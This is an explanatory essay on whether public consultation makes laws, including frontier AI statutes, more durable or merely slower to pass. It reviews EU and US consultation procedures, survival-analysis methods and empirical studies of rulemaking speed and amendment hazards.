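# Does public consultation make AI regulation more durable, or only slower?

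## What consultation is and how it could affect a law's life

In a public consultation, a government invites outsiders to comment on a planned law or rule before it is final. The outsiders may be companies, researchers, campaign groups, trade unions or private citizens. Most rich democracies consult in some form, and they have become better at it, at least by one measure. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, scores its members from 0 to 4 on how well they engage outsiders when they prepare laws. The average rose from 2.0 in 2014 to 2.26 in 2024, according to its *Stakeholder engagement in regulation*.

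Defenders of consultation expect it to produce a better-informed law that more people accept and that later governments leave alone. Critics expect it to delay the law by months and to create an opportunity for capture, in which a law is shaped to serve the regulated industry at the expense of its purpose. The disagreement has become more pressing with frontier AI statutes, which regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, because those models can change a good deal during a full consultation.

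### The forms of consultation

The widest form is the open call for comments, which anyone may answer. The European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, usually asks for comments before it has drafted a text. Under its *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), officials publish a "call for evidence", a document of three or four pages on the problem and the possible solutions, and leave it open for four weeks. If the proposal needs an impact assessment (a study of a planned law's likely effects), they normally add a public questionnaire and allow 12 weeks. The Commission does not have to reply to each respondent, but it must publish the contributions, a factual summary of them, and later a report on how far it took them into account. Since April 2026 it has also had a faster route for urgent proposals. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, the call for evidence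 in principle replaces the public consultation on this route, and the 12-week minimum no longer applies.

In the United States, the main open call is notice and comment, the procedure for rules that federal agencies write. It comes later, when the agency already has a proposal, and the duty to answer is stronger. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and typically takes comments for at least 30 days. It reviews them, changes the proposal if it sees fit, and publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments. It only has to answer "significant" comments, according to an earlier edition of the overview (Congressional Research Service, 2021). An agency may skip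 the procedure when it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies that do so often ask for comments afterwards but do not always respond to them, according to *Federal Rulemaking* by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

In a targeted consultation, officials pick whom to ask. This suits technical questions on which few people have anything to add, and it can be quick, but its quality depends on whom they invite. Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, complains that the Commission's revised framework sets no balance or transparency requirements for such meetings. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the risk of capture. An expert working group is a longer-lasting version, in which officials choose members for their knowledge and the group meets over months to advise or help with a draft.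 Its advice does not normally bind the government. Officials often combine open and closed forms of consultation on one proposal, as Bunea and Thomson (2014) note of the EU in *Consultations with interest groups and the empowerment of executives*.

Negotiated rulemaking goes further, because the outsiders help write the text. A US agency convenes a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, that represents all the affected interests. The committee tries to agree on a draft rule before the agency proposes one. Carey (2021), in *Negotiated Rulemaking*, explains that consensus means unanimity unless the members choose another definition. One committee on aircraft lavatories defined it as no more than two negative votes on each issue. The agency can reject the draft, though it rarely has reason to, and it must still put the proposal through notice and comment. Agencies have used the method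 less in recent years, partly because it takes so much of everyone's time.

A citizens' assembly brings in people with no professional stake. Organisers choose members of the public by lot, balance the group by traits such as age and region, give it expert briefings and ask it to vote on recommendations. Assemblies tend to meet before anyone has drafted a law. A government may promise a formal response, but it usually keeps the decision for itself or for parliament. Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion followed an assembly of this kind.

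### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

How consultation can affect a law depends on who makes the law and who can undo it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. To pass or repeal a federal statute in the US, both chambers of Congress must approve a bill and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Committees may hold hearings, but no general law requires Congress to invite or answer public comments. Courts can strike down a statute that violates the constitution. Federal law can also override a state statute, which is called preemption.

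An agency makes rules under power delegated by statute. To amend or repeal a rule, the agency must ordinarily go through notice and comment again. A court may vacate the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, infringed a constitutional right or broke a required procedure. Congress can also overturn a rule by joint resolution, which the Senate can consider under fast-track procedures.

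Executive orders are the easiest of the three to make and unmake. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, describes a customary review inside the government, often with three drafts and three rounds of comments from other agencies, but no enforceable duty to consult the public. Courts therefore decide lawsuits over orders on their substance, and hardly ever on how the president prepared them. The next president can simply revoke an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009.

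An agency must respond to commenters, and a court can enforce that duty. Legislatures usually have no such duty, so evidence about agency rules does not carry over directly to statutes.

### Measuring how long a law lasts

Durability here means how long a law stays in force and is applied in substance before it is repealed, weakened, postponed or struck down. No single number measures this, so researchers count narrower things, each of which can mislead in a different way.

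| Outcome | What a researcher counts | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Bills that become law, and the months from introduction to signature | Sponsors may drop hopeless bills before they consult anyone |
| Time to first amendment | Months until the legislature first changes the text | A corrected cross-reference counts as much as a deleted duty |
| Repeal | Whether and when the legislature removes the law | Officials can stop enforcing a law that stays on the books |
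| Postponement | Months by which the start date moves back | Some delays let firms and regulators prepare |
| Lawsuits filed | Court challenges per law or rule | Opponents seldom pay to fight a weak law |
| Lawsuits won | Share of challenges in which a court blocks some part | Parties settle or abandon many cases, so the decided ones are unusual |
| Compliance | Share of covered firms that do what the law requires | Firms comply easily with a law that asks little |

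For the outcomes that involve waiting, the usual measure is the hazard: the chance that a law not yet changed undergoes a change in a given month. The hazard ratio is the hazard in one group of laws divided by that in another. An invented example:

- Of 2,000 unconsulted laws still unamended on 1 March, the legislature amends 20 in March, a hazard of 1%.
- Of 2,000 consulted laws in the same position it amends 13, a hazard of 0.65%, so the hazard ratio is 0.65 and the rate is 35% lower.

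If those rates held steady, about 70% of the unconsulted laws and 79% of the consulted ones would remain unamended after three years (0.99 and 0.9935, each to the power of 36). But real rates change as laws age. *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) found that in France, Hungary, Italy and the UK, the hazard of a first amendment was highest in a law's first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply. Its statistical model allows for this by comparing laws of the same age, assuming that the ratio between the groups' hazards stays the same as the laws grow older. The model can also include young laws. A statute that has gone 14 months without amendment when the study ends contributes 14 months of survival, and the researcher does not have to guess what happens next.

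### How consultation could lengthen a law's life

The most obvious way consultation could affect a law's life is by giving drafters information. They often know less than outsiders about how a duty will work in practice, and a definition that someone corrects before enactment needs no amendment afterwards. Bunea and Thomson add that consultation can also provide political information about what legislators will accept. Before the Commission proposed carbon dioxide limits for new cars in 2007, it ran an online consultation from February to July, asking about matters such as the timetable and whether to include vans. Forty-five interest groups took part, and they split into a carmakers' camp and an environmental one. Since such groups also lobby national governments and the European Parliament, the Commission could see which points would be contested before it finished its text.

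Consultation may also widen the coalition behind a law, because a group that has won a clause has a reason to defend the statute that contains it. Brenner and Fazekas make a related argument that impact assessments, which usually include consultation, can protect a law against legislative drift, meaning change to a law because later majorities want something different from those who passed it. When a government has visibly weighed evidence and heard the affected parties, its successor finds it harder to undo the result. This could work even if the assessment never changed the bill, because the protection comes from the appearance of a technical and non-partisan process.

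Third, consultation could make a law seem fairer. The OECD holds that businesses and the public are more likely to comply with rules when they feel that officials have heard them. That seems plausible for a firm that lost a close argument, but less so for one that would save a great deal of money by not complying.

Consultation can also help a law survive in court. An agency that has answered the serious objections in writing can show that record to a judge who asks whether it acted arbitrarily. This effect should be strong for agency rules, much weaker for statutes, and close to absent for executive orders. But every procedural duty also gives challengers one more thing to allege that the agency got wrong.

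### How it could shorten or weaken one

Consultation gives a policy's opponents advance warning. In the classic account, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast asked why the US Congress keeps imposing slow procedures on agencies despite constant complaints about delay. They argued that an agency able to change policy overnight can present politicians with a change already made, which soon gains supporters and becomes hard to reverse. If the agency must first announce its plans and wait, the people who stand to lose have time to organise. McCubbins and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because it lets the coalition behind the original statute stop an agency that strays from it. But opponents of a good rule also get time to organise, and presumably so do opponents of a bill.

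Consultation can also add what political scientists call a veto gate, a point at which somebody can kill a policy. It has no formal veto power, but it works as a veto in practice if ministers will not proceed without the industry's assent, or if the legislative session ends while officials are still reading comments. Veto gates can also protect existing laws, however. In the model that McCubbins and colleagues use, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to any new law, so they cannot change a policy when every possible change would leave at least one of them worse off. A country with many veto gates may therefore be slow to pass laws and slow to change them, without consultation causing either.

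The last danger is dilution. Each concession to a commenter may be small, but together they may leave a law that does little. Such a law can be very durable. A reporting duty with no penalty, for example, may survive for decades because nobody finds it worth lobbying against, and it will look like a success in a table of hazard rates.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

Comparing consulted laws with unconsulted ones could mislead, because officials do not choose at random which laws to consult on. In its guidelines, the Commission has long asked for consultation on proposals with substantial economic, social or environmental effects, which are the ones people fight over. Bunea and Thomson found that the department in charge has wide discretion over whether to consult on other proposals. Emergency measures and low-impact laws are often exempt from impact assessment.

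An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a legislature passes 100 contested laws and 100 quiet ones. Without consultation, the monthly hazard is 2% for a contested law and 0.5% for a quiet one. Consultation cuts each hazard by 35%, and officials consult on 80 of the contested laws and 20 of the quiet ones. The average hazard is then about 1.1% for the consulted laws and 0.8% for the rest. The hazard ratio is about 1.4, so consultation looks harmful even though it lowered the hazard of every law that received it.

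The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Before choosing negotiated rulemaking, a US agency head has to consider whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" of consensus, so agencies tend to use the method for rules that were already likely to face little opposition. If officials in the example instead consulted on 80 quiet laws and 20 contested ones, and consultation had no effect, the hazard ratio would be about 0.47, and consultation would appear to halve the risk of amendment.

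Brenner and Fazekas control for measurable factors such as a law's length, its time in parliament, changes of government and economic growth, but still do not claim a causal effect. Time in parliament, for example, is hard to interpret because a long passage may mean careful deliberation or a bitter dispute, which should have opposite effects on what happens to the law later. More convincing evidence would come from a sudden change in the rules on when governments must consult, or from comparing laws just above and below a threshold for consultation.

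### Lasting laws and good laws

A law can last because it works, because it is harmless to those it regulates, or because its beneficiaries have enough votes to block repeal. An amendment is not always a defeat, since legislators need to correct mistakes and keep up with technology. Brenner and Fazekas accept that a first change may be a repair, and they treat repeated changes to the same law as a better sign of drift. Even repeated changes are an unreliable sign in a field that changes quickly, where a well-maintained law might need revision every year. Some laws should end on schedule. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the European Commission promises to make more use of sunset clauses, which set a date for a law to lapse, so that outdated laws do not stay in force.

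A dataset like Brenner and Fazekas's records whether a law changed in a given month, but not what the change did. A corrected definition and a severely weakened obligation both appear as a 1, so telling them apart requires reading the amendments.

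## Whether consultation helps a law pass, and how much time it takes

Most of the direct evidence on how consultation affects a law's passage comes from the European Union. The European Commission consults on only some of its proposals, so researchers can compare what happens to proposals with and without consultation. To become law, a proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. Researchers usually measure the time from the day the Commission presents a proposal to the day it is adopted. The 12 weeks of a full consultation come before this period, so they add to any delay the studies find.

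### Speed in the EU legislature

Rasmussen and Toshkov (2013), in *The effect of stakeholder involvement on legislative duration*, found that proposals took longer to get through the legislative stage when they followed a consultation, even though consultation lets officials hear objections before they write the text. They attribute the delay to bargaining, because legislators need more time after a consultation to form a coalition and reach a deal. Open and restricted consultations did not differ in this respect, so the Commission could not avoid the delay by limiting who was invited.

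*In over their heads* (Chalmers, 2014) studied more than 750 proposals from 2009 to 2013 and also found that online consultations tended to slow legislation. But the slowdown was smaller where decision-makers and their staff had enough capacity to process the submissions. Part of the delay may therefore come from understaffing, which a government could reduce without consulting less.

Disagreement among the people consulted is another cause of delay. Lei (2023), in *Political factors affecting European Union legislative decision-making speed*, found that the more sharply stakeholders disagreed about a proposal in the consultation, the longer the legislative process took. It took longer still when stakeholders were hostile and the member states were also divided. This makes it harder to blame consultation for the delay, because a consultation may record a conflict that would have slowed the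 law anyway. For example, the carmakers and environmental groups who answered the Commission's 2007 questionnaire on car emissions would presumably have fought over the limits without it.

Other features of a law also affect its speed, and a comparison of consulted and unconsulted proposals has to allow for them. According to Lei's review of earlier research, laws take longer when the Parliament is involved, when the Council must vote unanimously rather than by majority, and when they are directives, which member states must turn into national law, rather than regulations, which apply directly. Still, these studies provide no evidence that consultation speeds up the legislative stage, and a moderate slowdown looks more likely than no effect.

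### How much of its text the Commission keeps

Bunea and Thomson asked whether consultation helps the Commission get what it proposed. They studied 54 proposals that the Council first discussed after the EU's enlargement in 2004. Interviews, mainly with officials from the member states and the Commission, yielded 151 issues on which the participants disagreed. For each issue, the officials placed every participant's position on a scale from 0 to 100, and Bunea and Thomson compared the Commission's position with the law as adopted.

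One of these issues was whether to base the rules in the car emissions proposal on a car's weight or its footprint. Weight suited the makers of heavy cars and had the broadest support in the consultation. The Commission proposed it, along with Germany, Poland and several other governments, while the Parliament preferred footprint. The final law used weight, so the Commission counts as successful on that issue.

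Across all the issues, the Commission got exactly its own position 27% of the time after an open consultation and 14% of the time without one. After allowing for how much support the proposal had and how technical it was, Bunea and Thomson estimated the Commission's chance of success at 44% when more than 150 groups took part and 11% when there was no open consultation. Open consultations with up to 50 groups had a weaker positive effect, and targeted consultations had no significant effect.

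These estimates are imprecise. The group with more than 150 participants consists of 23 issues from only eight proposals. The 95% confidence intervals are 27% to 61% with a large consultation and 2% to 19% without an open consultation. These intervals do not overlap, so the direction of the result is fairly certain, but the true difference could be considerably smaller than the fourfold difference between the central estimates.

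The Commission won more often on consulted proposals, even though they did not start out with more support. In both groups, participants with about 38% of the voting power, weighted by how much they cared about the issue, agreed with the Commission at the outset. This counts against the idea, described earlier, that consultation helps mainly by providing political information. If it worked by telling officials what legislators would accept, consulted proposals should have had more support from the start. Bunea and Thomson suggest that a wide consultation instead lets officials claim expertise and speak for the people affected, and makes them feel entitled to press their case.

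The result is compatible with the slower legislative stage, since an executive can win more of its text and still wait longer for the law to pass. If Commission officials feel entitled to insist after a large consultation, they may prolong negotiations by holding out for a clause they would otherwise have traded away. Their opponents, who had an early chance to organise, may do the same. Complexity could also explain some of the pattern. The consulted proposals in Bunea and Thomson's sample had an average of 30 recitals (the opening paragraphs that give a law's reasons), against 19 for the others, and more complicated laws plausibly take longer to negotiate. No study has yet measured both speed and content for the same proposals, so the link between the two remains a guess.

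The Commission can also get its text through the legislature even if that text is weak. Bunea and Thomson compare the final law with the Commission's published proposal. If an industry had persuaded the Commission to soften its draft before publication, and the legislators then accepted the softer version, this would count as a success for the Commission.

### Bills that never became law

None of this research measures whether consultation raises a bill's chance of passing. Bunea and Thomson compare proposals with adopted laws, and a study of the time between proposal and adoption starts with the Commission's proposal. Both therefore leave out any plan that officials dropped before proposing it because the consultation went badly.

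Consultation can raise the share of proposed laws that pass while reducing the number that pass. Suppose a government has 100 planned laws. Without consultation, it proposes all of them and the legislature passes 70. With consultation, it learns that 30 of the plans face fierce opposition and drops them, and the legislature passes 60 of the remaining 70. The success rate rises from 70% to 86%, but the country ends up with ten fewer laws. Whether that is a loss depends on what those laws contained. Consultation could also save bills that would otherwise have failed, and a count of proposals would miss some of that effect too, because it doesn't show how those bills would have fared without consultation.

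A bill can also fail at the last step, as California's AI safety bill SB 1047 did when the governor vetoed it in 2024. A proper test of whether consultation helps a law pass would follow each of a government's announced plans to enactment, defeat or abandonment, and record who the government consulted and when. Researchers can do part of this for US agency rules, because agencies have to publish most of their proposals, and researchers can count the ones that never become final rules.

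### Where the time goes in a US rule

An agency first decides that it needs a rule, which may follow a new statute, a petition or a problem its staff have noticed. It then drafts the text and analyses the likely effects. If the rule is significant, the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations, which generally has 90 days to review it. The agency then puts the proposed rule through notice and comment, updates its analyses and often sends the revised rule to OIRA again before publishing the final version.

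In 2009 GAO traced 16 rules through this process at four agencies. Its figures for the individual rules give the following averages, in years:

| Agency | Start of work to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
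| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| All 16 rules | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

A comment window of 30 to 60 days takes up 2% to 4% of the average total of 51 months, and 5% to 10% of the time after the proposal. Abolishing the window would have brought the average rule forward by only a month or two.

Formal White House review is not the main cause of slow rulemaking either. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, put it at 3% to 9% of the total time for economically significant rules, which are roughly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. *'Midnight Rules' Take Years to Cross the Finish Line*, by Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours stronger regulation, gives figures that work out to about 11% (115 days of review in an average of 2.8 years) for rules finished outside presidential transitions.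 Review may add more time than these figures show. The Legal Planet post notes that OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, can get involved informally before the formal review begins, and that an agency may spend extra time preparing a draft that will survive it, but nobody has good data on either.

An agency that expects hostile comments during consultation has to prepare for them before it publishes anything, and then has to answer them. According to GAO, EPA spent more than $13 million on expert panels, public meetings, travel and analyses for a group of seven drinking-water rules. But some of the elapsed time is waiting. Officials told GAO that rules get set aside when managers' priorities change, so a rule that takes four years does not get four years of continuous work.

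### The ossification debate

Many American legal scholars believe that procedure has made rulemaking so slow that agencies struggle to do their jobs, a problem they call ossification. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, trace the fullest statement of the argument to a 1992 article by Thomas McGarity, a law professor. On this account, courts began to demand much fuller justifications for rules, and Congress and the White House added their own requirements. By the mid-1970s agencies were taking longer over each rule, abandoning more proposals and turning to informal policy statements that need no comment period. McGarity noted that the Federal Trade Commission generally took one to two years to finish a proposed rule when it began issuing broad rules in 1962. He thought that thirty years later an average rule might take five years.

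Yackee and Yackee studied the US Department of the Interior, which manages federal land, national parks and wildlife. They collected all 2,792 of its notice-and-comment proposals from 1950 to 1990 and compared those made up to 1975 with those made afterwards. The department issued over 50% more proposals and final rules a year in the later period. It finalised a similar share of its proposals in both periods, nearly 89% in the earlier one and nearly 88% in the later one.

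Rulemaking did become slower. Up to 1975, the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them. After that, it finished about 65% within a year and needed two years to reach 90%. Even so, only 17 rules in the whole dataset, less than 1%, took five years or more.

Yackee and Yackee argue that a slower process is not necessarily too slow, because the public benefited from the extra time. The average final rule from the National Park Service, one of the department's agencies, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer commenters properly. In 1959, a typical rule addressed comments in a single sentence that did not reveal whether the agency had received any. A 1986 rule on structures and signs in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, included nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments.

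The pattern is similar across the rest of the federal government. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, found that most agencies issue rules fairly quickly after proposing them. The median was 12 months, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013). *What Regulatory Ossification?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of regulation, gives a median of 401 days.

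Rules that went through White House review tended to finish sooner than others. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) discusses this result, which comes from an analysis of 14,495 rules that accounted for deadlines and departmental budgets. Review was associated with extra delay only for the minority of rules that had already taken about 21 months. Yackee and Yackee suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will see. But agencies may already have been giving those rules priority, in which case review did not speed them up. The same article describes a study by Stuart Shapiro that matched US states with different procedural requirements and found that the pace of rulemaking depended on party politics rather than on the procedures.

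Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior data could not settle the question, partly because they measure time only from the proposal. Courts can reject a final rule that the proposal did not adequately foreshadow, or that relies on data the agency did not disclose at that stage, so agencies try to have the rule almost finished before they propose it. Pierce cites a study of 90 EPA rules by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, in which the average rule took four years to reach the proposal and another year and a half to become final. Pierce applies that ratio to the Interior Department and suggests that most of its rules took up to six or eight years. That extrapolation seems doubtful, because the EPA rules set limits on toxic air pollution and much of Interior's work was more routine. But the basic objection is sound, and GAO's 16 rules also spent more time before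 the proposal than after it.

Pierce also argues that ossification affects the hundred or so economically significant rules that agencies issue each year, where the stakes are high and a lawsuit is likely, rather than ordinary rules. Pierce concedes that most studies of such rules cover only one or a few cases, but broader figures do suggest that they are slow. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* shows that they take 2.4 years on average, and that those finished in 2015 took 3.4. Medical Xpress (2014), a health news site, reported a median of 7.3 years for the FDA's most important rules between 2000 and 2012, including the work before the proposal.

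It is still unclear whether procedure causes the delay. In the Interior data, from 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but slightly fewer than 60% of its rules under the Endangered Species Act. Both groups went through notice and comment, so the difference is more likely due to the harder science and angrier opponents involved in decisions about endangered species. The Cato Institute (2014) found that rules with more comments took longer to reach publication. This fits that explanation, but it may also simply reflect the time it takes to read comments.

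Selection is a problem here as well. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they cannot observe controversial rules that agencies decided not to propose. They also concentrate on rules that went through notice and comment. GAO found that from 2003 to 2010, agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal for comment. Some of those rules were routine or urgent. If agencies skipped the procedure for others because it would have taken too long, studying mainly the rules that went through it makes it look less burdensome than it is.

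Agencies typically finish an everyday rule about a year after proposing it, so "ossification" is, on balance, a poor description of that kind of rulemaking. The term does fit the time taken by the most important rules, but the evidence that procedure causes the delay is weak. A federal rule on frontier AI would very probably be one of the slow ones.

### Negotiating the rule first

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) checked this against all 35 rules that federal agencies had completed this way by the end of 1996. The rules took an average of 835 days, and a median of 651, from the announcement of the negotiation to the final rule. Times ranged from 179 days for a rule on the operation of drawbridges over the Chicago River to almost seven years for one on protecting farmworkers from pesticides.

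Earlier claims of large time savings rested on very few cases. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong compared four negotiated EPA rules with the agency's other substantial rules from the same period. The negotiated rules took an average of 778 days and the whole group 1,108. The Clinton administration cited this 11-month difference in favour of the method. But the medians were almost identical, at 868 and 872 days. Coglianese looked at all 12 negotiated rules that EPA had finished and found an average of 1,013 days, which reduces the saving to about three months. Three more were still pending, and if EPA had finished them at the end of 1996, the average would have been 1,129 days, three weeks longer than for EPA's substantial rules in general.

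Coglianese's way of measuring time probably made negotiation look faster than it was. Kerwin and Furlong started counting when a rule entered EPA's internal tracking system, while Coglianese started at the public notice that the agency intended to negotiate. For the four rules in both studies, the later start cut more than four months off the average. The averages also leave out 13 negotiations, nearly a fifth of those announced, that agencies abandoned before the committee reached a consensus.

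Philip Harter, a prominent advocate of the method, objected that some of the delays had nothing to do with negotiating. For example, Congress amended the Clean Air Act soon after one committee met to discuss leaks from chemical equipment, and EPA folded the committee's rule into a much larger one. Coglianese replied that new legislation delays ordinary rules too. With only 12 completed EPA rules, one or two unlucky cases can noticeably shift the average, so the figures cannot rule out a modest time saving, though they make a large one unlikely.

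Negotiation also takes more work per month. In a 1987 assessment, EPA reported that managers who negotiated for it spent far more time on those rules than they ordinarily spent on a single rule. After the talks ended, their staff still had to do the usual drafting and notice and comment.

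## Whether consulted laws last longer

Brenner and Fazekas conducted the largest study of whether careful preparation makes a law last. They examined every law that France, Hungary, Italy and the UK enacted from 2006 to 2012, more than 2,500 in all, and recorded the months in which the legislature amended each one and whether the government had published an impact assessment beforehand. The four countries require or at least recommend an assessment for most laws, but the share with a published one ranged from 2.5% in Hungary to 48.1% in the UK.

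### The main result

Brenner and Fazekas used a Cox model, a type of survival analysis that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. In the model's simplest form, the hazard of a law at age t is h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx), where h₀(t) is the hazard of an unassessed law of that age, x is 1 if the law had an assessment and 0 if it did not, and e^β is the hazard ratio. Other characteristics of the law and the government go into the exponent in the same way.

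Suppose 1,000 laws have gone 14 months without amendment, 200 of which had an assessment, and the legislature then amends one of the 1,000. If assessments make no difference, the chance that the amended law had an assessment is 20%. If the hazard ratio is 0.65, the chance is 14%. Fitting the model means finding the ratio that best matches all the amendments in the data.

Brenner and Fazekas estimated that the rate of first amendment was 32% to 42% lower for assessed laws than for unassessed ones (a ratio of 0.58 to 0.68), depending on the controls. One of the versions with the most controls gives a ratio of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.87, calculated from its standard error.

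If the hazard for unassessed laws were 1.5% a month, about 70% of them would be unchanged after 24 months, compared with about 79% of assessed laws at a hazard ratio of 0.65. The confidence interval for the ratio gives a range of 73% to 84% for assessed laws. Assessed laws would take about 37 months to fall to 70%, but the 13 months gained would have to be weighed against the time the assessment took. Since the real hazard peaks in the first 20 to 30 months, most of any benefit should come early in a law's life.

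For repeated amendments, Brenner and Fazekas estimated a ratio between 0.51 and 0.72. Their article reports this as a reduction of 38% to 49%, but the 38% is a mistake, since a ratio of 0.72 is a reduction of only 28%. The 38% also appears in *The Promises of Big Data for Parliamentary Research and Evidence-Based Policy Making*, a set of slides by Brenner, Fazekas and Benoît (2023). The slides describe a new collection of more than 50,000 laws, but their percentages for impact assessments match those in the earlier article, so they do not seem to come from a new test.

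### After a change of government

The association was strongest when power changed hands. Brenner and Fazekas marked each month in which the government had a different left-right leaning from the one that enacted the law. Multiplying their estimates together gives the following rates of repeated amendment, relative to an unassessed law whose own side is still in office:

| Government in office | No impact assessment | Impact assessment |
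|---|---|---|
| Same leaning as at enactment | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Different leaning | 1.30 | 0.69 |

Assessed and unassessed laws hardly differed in durability while the same side stayed in power. This is evidence against the idea that assessments help by improving drafting, because a better-drafted law should need fewer corrections under any government. It fits better with the argument that an assessment makes a law look technical and non-partisan, which matters only once the other side takes power.

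However, neither account easily explains the figure of 0.69. If assessments protect a law from a hostile new government, a change of government should raise that law's risk by less than it raises the risk for other laws. There is no obvious reason for the risk to fall below its level under the side that passed the law.

Hungary may account for some of this. About half the laws in the sample were Hungarian, and only 31 of those had an assessment. Hungary's new government also made many legislative changes soon after taking office in 2010. The model allows for Hungary having a different average rate of amendment, but not for a surge after one election. Such a surge would raise the amendment rate for unassessed laws under a new government and make assessments look more protective than they were.

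### Four countries with different results

Brenner and Fazekas also ran the analysis separately for each country. The intervals in this table follow from their standard errors.

| Country | Laws | Laws amended by the end of 2012 | Hazard ratio with an assessment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 369 | 106 | 0.50 | 0.24 to 1.08 |
| Italy | 454 | 80 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.53 |
| UK | 222 | 116 | 1.30 | 0.78 to 2.17 |
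| Hungary | 1,140 | 241 | 4.40 | 2.52 to 7.70 |

The French figure leaves out many laws with no record of how long they spent in parliament. When those laws are included, the ratio is 0.33, clearly below 1.

Hungary's result rests on few assessed laws, and a political body, rather than an independent one, reviews the quality of its assessments. The UK's result is harder to explain. Its system was the most thorough of the four, with assessments covering almost everything from trade to gender equality, so any benefit should have been easiest to see there, but the UK interval excludes the pooled estimate of 0.65.

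Brenner and Fazekas suggest two explanations. Officials may choose to assess laws with wide effects and many affected groups, which legislatures are more likely to revisit anyway. Or governments may use assessments to neutralise opposition to controversial laws, and the controversy returns when the balance of power shifts. Either could hide a real benefit of assessment in the UK. The choice of which laws to assess could also have created a false benefit in France and Italy. Emergency measures are often exempt from assessment, and the period covers the 2008 financial crisis, when governments passed some laws in a hurry. If those laws soon needed changing, unassessed laws would seem less durable for reasons unrelated to the lack of assessment. The model includes economic growth, which only partly corrects for this.

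Another limitation is that the study measured impact assessments, which combine consultation with cost estimates, a comparison of options and sometimes a plan for evaluating the law later. The data record only whether a law had an assessment, so a brief formality counts the same as a year of serious work. Some governments presumably also consulted on laws they did not assess. The ratio of 0.65 therefore can't be read as the effect of consultation, and it is unclear whether the true effect would be larger or smaller.

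In the pooled data, laws that spent longer in parliament did not survive longer, although they should have if open argument before enactment made laws last. Doubling the time in parliament was associated with a hazard about 7% higher, although the result was only borderline significant. Slower laws were amended sooner in Hungary but later in Italy. Time in parliament is a poor measure of consultation, since a bill can sit untouched for months, but the pooled result does not support the idea that slowness itself makes laws more durable.

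### Who is in power, and who benefits

Other research on durability mostly concerns politics rather than procedure. In *EU law revisions and legislative drift*, Borghetto and Mäder (2014) followed 158 major EU acts from 1958 to 2003 and found that major revisions were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had moved since enactment. Similarly, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that a change in the US government's ideology raised the risk that federal programmes would be modified, while the government's strength mattered less. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that they estimated the risk at 4% to 5% a year during a programme's first decade, counting both programmes that end and those that change form.

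Repeal follows a partisan pattern too. Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead ran a survival analysis of major repeals by the US Congress from 1877 to 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes how repeals spiked when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned from a long period in the minority. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994, after decades without control of both chambers, met both conditions, and within a few years Congress had repealed the national speed limit and the main cash benefit for poor families.

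By contrast, Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. One of the main promises of consultation is that it catches defects before enactment. But if repeal depends mostly on which party holds power and how united it is, a well-drafted law is not much safer from repeal than a badly drafted one. Good drafting could still reduce the number of smaller corrections.

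The evidence conflicts on whether laws backed by broader coalitions last longer. Consultation is supposed to help partly by bringing more groups on board, but Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that US laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at enactment each made later amendment more likely. One possible reason is that a compromise leaves each side with something it wants to change as soon as it has the votes.

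The European results point in the opposite direction. In Brenner and Fazekas's data, each extra percentage point of seats held by the largest governing party was associated with a hazard about 5% higher in most versions of the model, and laws passed by coalition governments lasted somewhat longer. Ragusa's earlier work on landmark US laws may reconcile some of these findings. It found that unified government helped a law survive its first few years but made change more likely in the long run. None of these studies measured support among the companies or campaign groups that a consultation reaches, so they are only an indirect guide. Still, they suggest that adding concessions to win support is not a dependable way to make a law last.

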